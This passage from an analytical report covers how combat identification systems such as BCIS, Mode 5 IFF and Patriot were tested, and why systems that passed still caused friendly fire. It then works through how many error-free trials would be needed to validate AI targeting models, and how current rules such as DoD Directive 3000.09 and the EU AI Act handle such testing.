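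The 95% applied only when both vehicles carried the device, and the army first planned to buy 1,520 sets. GAO's *Minimizing Friendly Fire* (1993) lists more than 2,300 Abrams tanks and 2,200 Bradley fighting vehicles in the 1991 deployment, along with over 50,000 trucks and light vehicles. If the army had put every set on a tank or a Bradley, about a third of those vehicles would have had one. If they had met at random, both would have carried a set in 11% of encounters. The actual share would have been higher, because the army would have equipped whole units together. But fixed-wing aircraft, which killed 9 of the 35 Americans who died from friendly fire in that war, would not have carried the device.

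John Hawley, the army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, distinguishes technical from operational reliability. Technical reliability is how often a device gives the right answer in a test. Operational reliability is the share of all engagement opportunities in which using the device leads to a correct classification. It depends on whether the target carries a transponder, whether the equipment works that day, whether the shooter waits for the answer, and how he responds to an "unknown" result. In one example, a device with a technical reliability of 95% would have confirmed a friend in about 11% of encounters between friendly armoured vehicles and left the gunner to his own judgement in the rest.

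GAO recommended that the army hold off producing BCIS until it knew whether the device would fit its long-term plans. The Pentagon replied that American forces might otherwise go ten years or more without a substantial improvement. In 1996 the Defense Science Board agreed that BCIS would be the best choice if the Pentagon had to decide immediately. Supporters of the main alternative, digital networks that share every vehicle's position, promised "a 90% solution" at lower cost.

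The Pentagon never fully funded BCIS. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) reports that the army had committed $132.4 million to it by the end of fiscal 2000 and planned to spend another $86.5 million to finish development and equip one division. The army had not provided the $918.5 million it needed for its full objective of 16,414 sets. Inside Defense reports that the Pentagon's inspector general recommended halting production until the army could show that it could afford the programme. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, dated February 2003, the month before the United States invaded Iraq, shows no development money after fiscal 2004.

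In April 2003 the manufacturer Raytheon announced a successor. Army Technology quotes the company's claim that it identified friendly vehicles in under a second, at more than three miles, in all weather and with more than 98% accuracy. Like the 95%, this figure covers friendly forces who carry the device, and neither measures how often a gunner would fire on someone without one.

### Requirements in words

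The Pentagon also set requirements for identification across all its forces, but mostly without numbers. According to GAO, it asked in 1992 and again in 1998 for "positive, timely, and reliable" identification of friends, foes and neutrals (including civilians), classification of foes by type and nationality, and the ability to tell one friend from another. None of these requirements specified an error rate, so no test could show that a system had failed to meet them. US Joint Forces Command later wrote an overarching requirements document, but GAO found that the Pentagon still had no complete plan for how the various systems should work together. An earlier attempt at such a plan had left out soldiers on foot.

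The 2005 briefing reproduces 14 standard measures that testers might have used for the task of positively identifying friendly forces, such as the percentage of friendly aircraft destroyed by friendly fire and the percentage of friends identified as enemies. The task description also mentions protecting neutrals, but none of the measures counts neutrals or civilians mistaken for enemies, so a commander could score perfectly on all 14 while shooting at civilians.

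The briefing proposes, as notional values, that a sensor should identify 90% of targets correctly and misidentify fewer than 5% of friends as enemies. The 5% limit is too loose for a war with many friends and few enemies. If air defences had misidentified 5% of the 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 2003, they would have mistaken about 2,050 friendly flights for enemy ones. The limit would have to be hundreds of times lower to be useful there.

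The National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* (2002) found that the British defence ministry's models assumed friendly fire would cause 10–15% of casualties. This figure described losses, not the performance of identification equipment. The auditors recommended collecting data from joint operations and exercises, and considering how each relevant new purchase would affect identification. Without that data, the ministry could not have judged whether a new device had reduced friendly fire's share of casualties.

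### Mode 5

Mode 5, the current encrypted version of IFF, has a longer public test record. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, examined it repeatedly and reported whether equipment had met its thresholds, but did not publish the thresholds. In 2009 DOT&E found the system unready for its main operational test. It displayed false targets, swapped identities between tracks, fell below the reliability threshold, and was incompatible in several ways with the Aegis system on destroyers.

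The table gives the two large tests that followed, as described in DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* and DOT&E's later accounts.

| | October–November 2011 | June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions** | Navy ships and aircraft, with some Air Force fighters; bad weather and problems in running the test cut it short | Two weeks off the US East Coast, with American and allied aircraft playing both sides; 272 of 294 planned flights took place |
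| **Result** | Each component met its threshold; too little data to judge the whole system | Ten or more types of aircraft and ground equipment worked together; Patriot and Aegis had deficiencies |
| **What happened next** | The Navy approved full production in July 2012 and issued new software | DOT&E required Patriot and Aegis to return for another joint test |

The 2011 test also revealed short battery life, anti-tamper features that triggered too easily, and difficulty loading the encryption keys. Faults like these can stop a friendly transponder from replying. DOT&E's most serious finding was that problems connecting Mode 5 to Aegis could cause incorrect decisions to fire, "with potentially severe consequences". DOT&E published its report the same month the Navy approved full production. The approval was consistent with the requirement because each component had passed.

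Early accounts of the 2013 test were more optimistic than the final one. Before the analysis was complete, DOT&E reported no new deficiencies linked to Mode 5 and thought the test had helped to resolve its concerns. A year later, it had documented the problems with Patriot and Aegis in a classified assessment. Neither system could yet fully use the last query before weapon release, which is meant to catch a friend whose transponder is on standby. The Aegis ship could not bring its interrogator online at the start because the Navy's published startup instructions were wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities over Link 16, so analysts reconstructed the data after the exercise, which would be too late to stop a missile in battle.

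DOT&E expected the next joint test in fiscal 2017 or 2018. When the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024, the fault lay in how IFF worked with Aegis. Testers had found a weakness in the same connection in 2011, though it may not have been the same fault.

### Coalition trials

Mode 5 had thresholds, though DOT&E did not publish them. The large coalition field trials were mostly demonstrations, and nobody published a pass mark for them.

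A set of American tests in the early 1990s let missile batteries and fighters defend the same airspace. The Defense Science Board reports that "fratricide" exceeded 30% in some cases. It thought the figure too high to take at face value, because the forces had not practised defending airspace this way, but the figure was a fair estimate of what might happen if they tried it unpractised in a war. The tests led to an annual exercise devoted to identification, first held in September 1995 on a budget of $10 million a year. The board praised the exercise's quick and detailed briefings on what had gone wrong, but thought its resources too small for its aims.

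Urgent Quest was the largest trial of ground identification. It ran on Salisbury Plain in England from 19 September to 9 October 2005 to show how well new technologies prevented friendly fire, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia demonstrates device for preventing battlefield friendly fire*. FlightGlobal reported that it involved 800 military personnel from nine countries, 94 vehicles, 12 aircraft and 130 identification systems. Organisers planned a final report for March 2006, but the trial's error rates do not seem to have been published. An anonymous British industry insider later told Army Technology that coalition partners still had a "mishmash" of equipment and procedures.

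The Bold Quest exercises continued the series from September 2007, with more attention to aircraft and ground units identifying each other. Airforce Technology describes a second round in Florida in July 2008. After the 2009 exercise, an official said in Bain's *Improving coalition combat ID exercise wraps up* that the analysis would inform American and allied purchasing decisions. The 2013 test of Mode 5 took place within a later Bold Quest. DOT&E could require further testing of Patriot and Aegis because they had not met a set standard, whereas a demonstration without one produces only a list of promising devices.

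### Why systems that passed still failed

Most failures after a successful test have one of a few explanations. Sometimes the testers examined the individual parts but not the whole chain, as with Mode 5 in 2011. Sometimes the war differed from the test, as it did for Patriot in 2003. Sometimes the crew behaved differently from the test's operators because nobody had trained them to doubt the machine.

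The fourth explanation is that testers found the problem and nobody fixed it, as with Patriot's misclassified tracks and poor Mode 4 identification. In 1996, the Defense Science Board was already hearing conflicting accounts of how well that generation of IFF worked in the field. By then the military had spent several billion dollars on it and installed it on some 14,500 aircraft and ships. The board recommended a thorough evaluation on the bench and in the field.

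Ordinary breakdowns further widen the gap between technical and operational reliability. DOT&E cites a Defense Science Board finding from 2000 that 80% of defence systems brought to operational testing did not achieve half their required reliability. That figure covers equipment failures rather than wrong identifications, but in a cooperative system equipment failures produce wrong identifications. A single accuracy figure also does not show the conditions in which a system works. DOT&E (2015) argued that operational testing is most useful for finding those conditions, since no system works in all conditions.

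### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system makes a mistake with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so high that this chance was below 5%, a clean record would be surprising. The highest plausible error rate, called the 95% upper bound, is therefore the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

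because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without an error, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100. A single error in the test pushes the bound up to about 4.7/n.

| To show an error rate below | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 59,900 | About 94,900 |

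The first row corresponds to BCIS's 95%, which an army could prove in an afternoon of testing. The last row corresponds to the rate at which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If each flight in the 2013 Mode 5 test had been one trial, an error that occurs in one flight in 20,000 would have had little more than a 1% chance of appearing. An exercise of that size can reveal a broken connection, but it cannot show that a deadly error is rare enough to accept.

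The trials must also be independent. A drone camera that records 25 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in two minutes, but if they show the same five people walking down the same road, the test contains closer to five trials than 3,000.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Three thousand error-free trials in a dry Afghan valley are weak evidence of how a system will perform in Ukrainian snow. A force that wants the same assurance by day and by night, in summer and in winter, needs about 3,000 trials for each of the four combinations, or 12,000 in all. It can pool the trials only if it has reason to believe the error rate is the same in all four, and the tests of detectors in darkness and rain showed that error rates change with conditions.

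Testers need to count wrongly flagged civilians and missed fighters separately. To show that a system wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000, they need 3,000 civilians, regardless of how many fighters are in the test. To show that it misses fewer than one fighter in 20, they need 59 fighters. A test set split evenly between fighters and civilians therefore wastes effort, because wrongly flagging civilians, the error that kills bystanders, needs the most trials. Testers must also know for certain which people were civilians.

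### Retraining starts the count again

A transponder that passes a test in March will be much the same in June, but an AI model retrained in between will not. Retraining adjusts the model's internal numbers throughout, and an improvement on one kind of image can come with new mistakes on another. Suppose an old model made 30 errors on 3,000 test images and the new one makes 20. Ten of those 20 may be errors that the old model never made, perhaps all on people carrying tools. Operators who had learned where the old model went wrong would not expect these new errors.

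Rerunning the old test after a software update catches some errors and takes little work. But the test becomes less useful if developers look at the failures and train on similar images, because the model will then do better on it than on images from the next town. Strict proof then requires fresh labelled images. Project Maven's team updated its software six times in just over a week in 2017. Testing each update on 3,000 new cases would have required 18,000 cases, each with a reliable answer.

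Earlier results still have some value after a small update, since a model that did well in many varied conditions will probably continue to do so. But nobody has a dependable rule for how much of the old evidence to carry over, and that likelihood is weak support for a claim of one error in 1,000. Mode 5 had a milder version of this problem. After the 2011 test, the Navy's programme office released new software for both transponders and interrogators, and DOT&E concluded that the fixes needed further testing.

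A model's test results do not stay valid even if the model is left unchanged, because the conditions it works in change. An army that tests a model in summer and uses the same version through the winter still knows only its summer error rate. A workable compromise is to update the model on a fixed schedule, test each new version on images its developers have never seen, and let operators use it only in the conditions where it has passed.

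### What present rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires realistic testing, and new tests after changes to check that safety features still work, but sets no maximum error rate. Senior officials must review certain new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

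The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment, a role close to the one Patriot had when it shot down friendly aircraft. Those systems must still pass tests. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. The terms of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the company published in February 2026, still cited the 2023 text.

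The larger gap is that the directive does not cover decision-support software. It governs weapons, and a program that compiles a list of targets is not a weapon. If an officer picks a name from the list and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb, a person has selected the target and no autonomous weapon has been used. The senior review would not have applied to the strikes in Kabul, Barisha or Minab, and an equivalent rule would not have applied to Lavender as the Israeli officers described it.

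DOT&E's December 2024 manual on the operational testing of systems that contain AI gives testers procedures but leaves each programme to set its own acceptable error rate. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E's staff cut to 46, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon also cut the civilian-protection staff who might have supplied information about wrongly identified people. Models that change every few weeks need more testing, though fewer testers may be enough for fewer or simpler systems. According to DOT&E, an earlier director who left after more than seven years used his last report to warn about "repeatedly fielding equipment that cannot be counted on in combat".

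The European Union's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biological traits. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks of whether a traveller matches a passport. National or EU law can also waive it for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not bind some of the people most likely to make an arrest. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying such obligations, to December 2027 at the latest.

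A second reviewer adds less protection than it might seem if both reviewers look at the same pair of photographs, because a close lookalike will tend to fool them both. The second reviewer would catch more mistakes by checking different evidence, such as where the suspect was that day.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that matches a face in a shopping street may therefore need two people to confirm the match, while an army that uses the same software to choose whom to attack does not. The law of war still binds the army but contains no equivalent procedure. The two-person rule also covers only software that identifies individuals, not software that classifies people as, for example, fighters or bystanders.

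### Whether strict tests cost lives

The strongest argument against demanding so much proof is that people keep making mistakes while testing continues. The Canadian game players shot 15–25% of friendly figures. An aid that cut that to 2% would be worth having long before anyone could show that it erred less than once in 1,000 cases. A strict test can also reject good systems. A system that errs once in 2,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials and failing a test that allows none.

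The Pentagon made much the same case for the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS) in 1993, when it warned of ten years without improvement. That year, the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress it could choose an imperfect system quickly or a better one later, with the risk that a war would start before the better one was ready.

The BCIS hardware had met the army's expectations by 1995, but the programme then ran for years without the money for full production, so its history does not support blaming the tests for the delay. Part of the delay came from uncertainty over whether the device would fit with other systems, which better joint testing might have settled sooner. The opposite problem arose with Patriot, which the army sent to war with faults that tests had already found.

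The objection is right that "better than the people it assists" is often the proper standard, but that claim also needs testing, though with fewer trials. To show that a system with a 2% false-alarm rate beats people with a 5% rate, testers need roughly 590 cases for each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about a fifth of the 3,000 trials needed to show a rate below one in 1,000. They must measure the people as well as the machine, which Maven's team struggled to do, and also the two working together, since a good aid can make its user less careful.

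How much proof to require should also depend on the harm a tool's mistakes can cause. A program that warns an analyst that a school stands at a planned target wastes a few minutes when it is wrong, so delaying it for thousands of trials would be hard to justify. A program that proposes people to attack can get someone killed each time it is wrong and its reviewer agrees, so strict proof before use is reasonable, even if it delays a system that later turns out to be good.

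A force can shorten the delay by running a new system alongside its analysts without showing them its answers. The analysts still decide independently, the system is tested under the conditions of actual use, and its mistakes harm nobody. At more than 400 targets a day, the pace of the first month of the Iran war, such a trial would collect 3,000 cases in about a week. Establishing what each target really was would take much longer.
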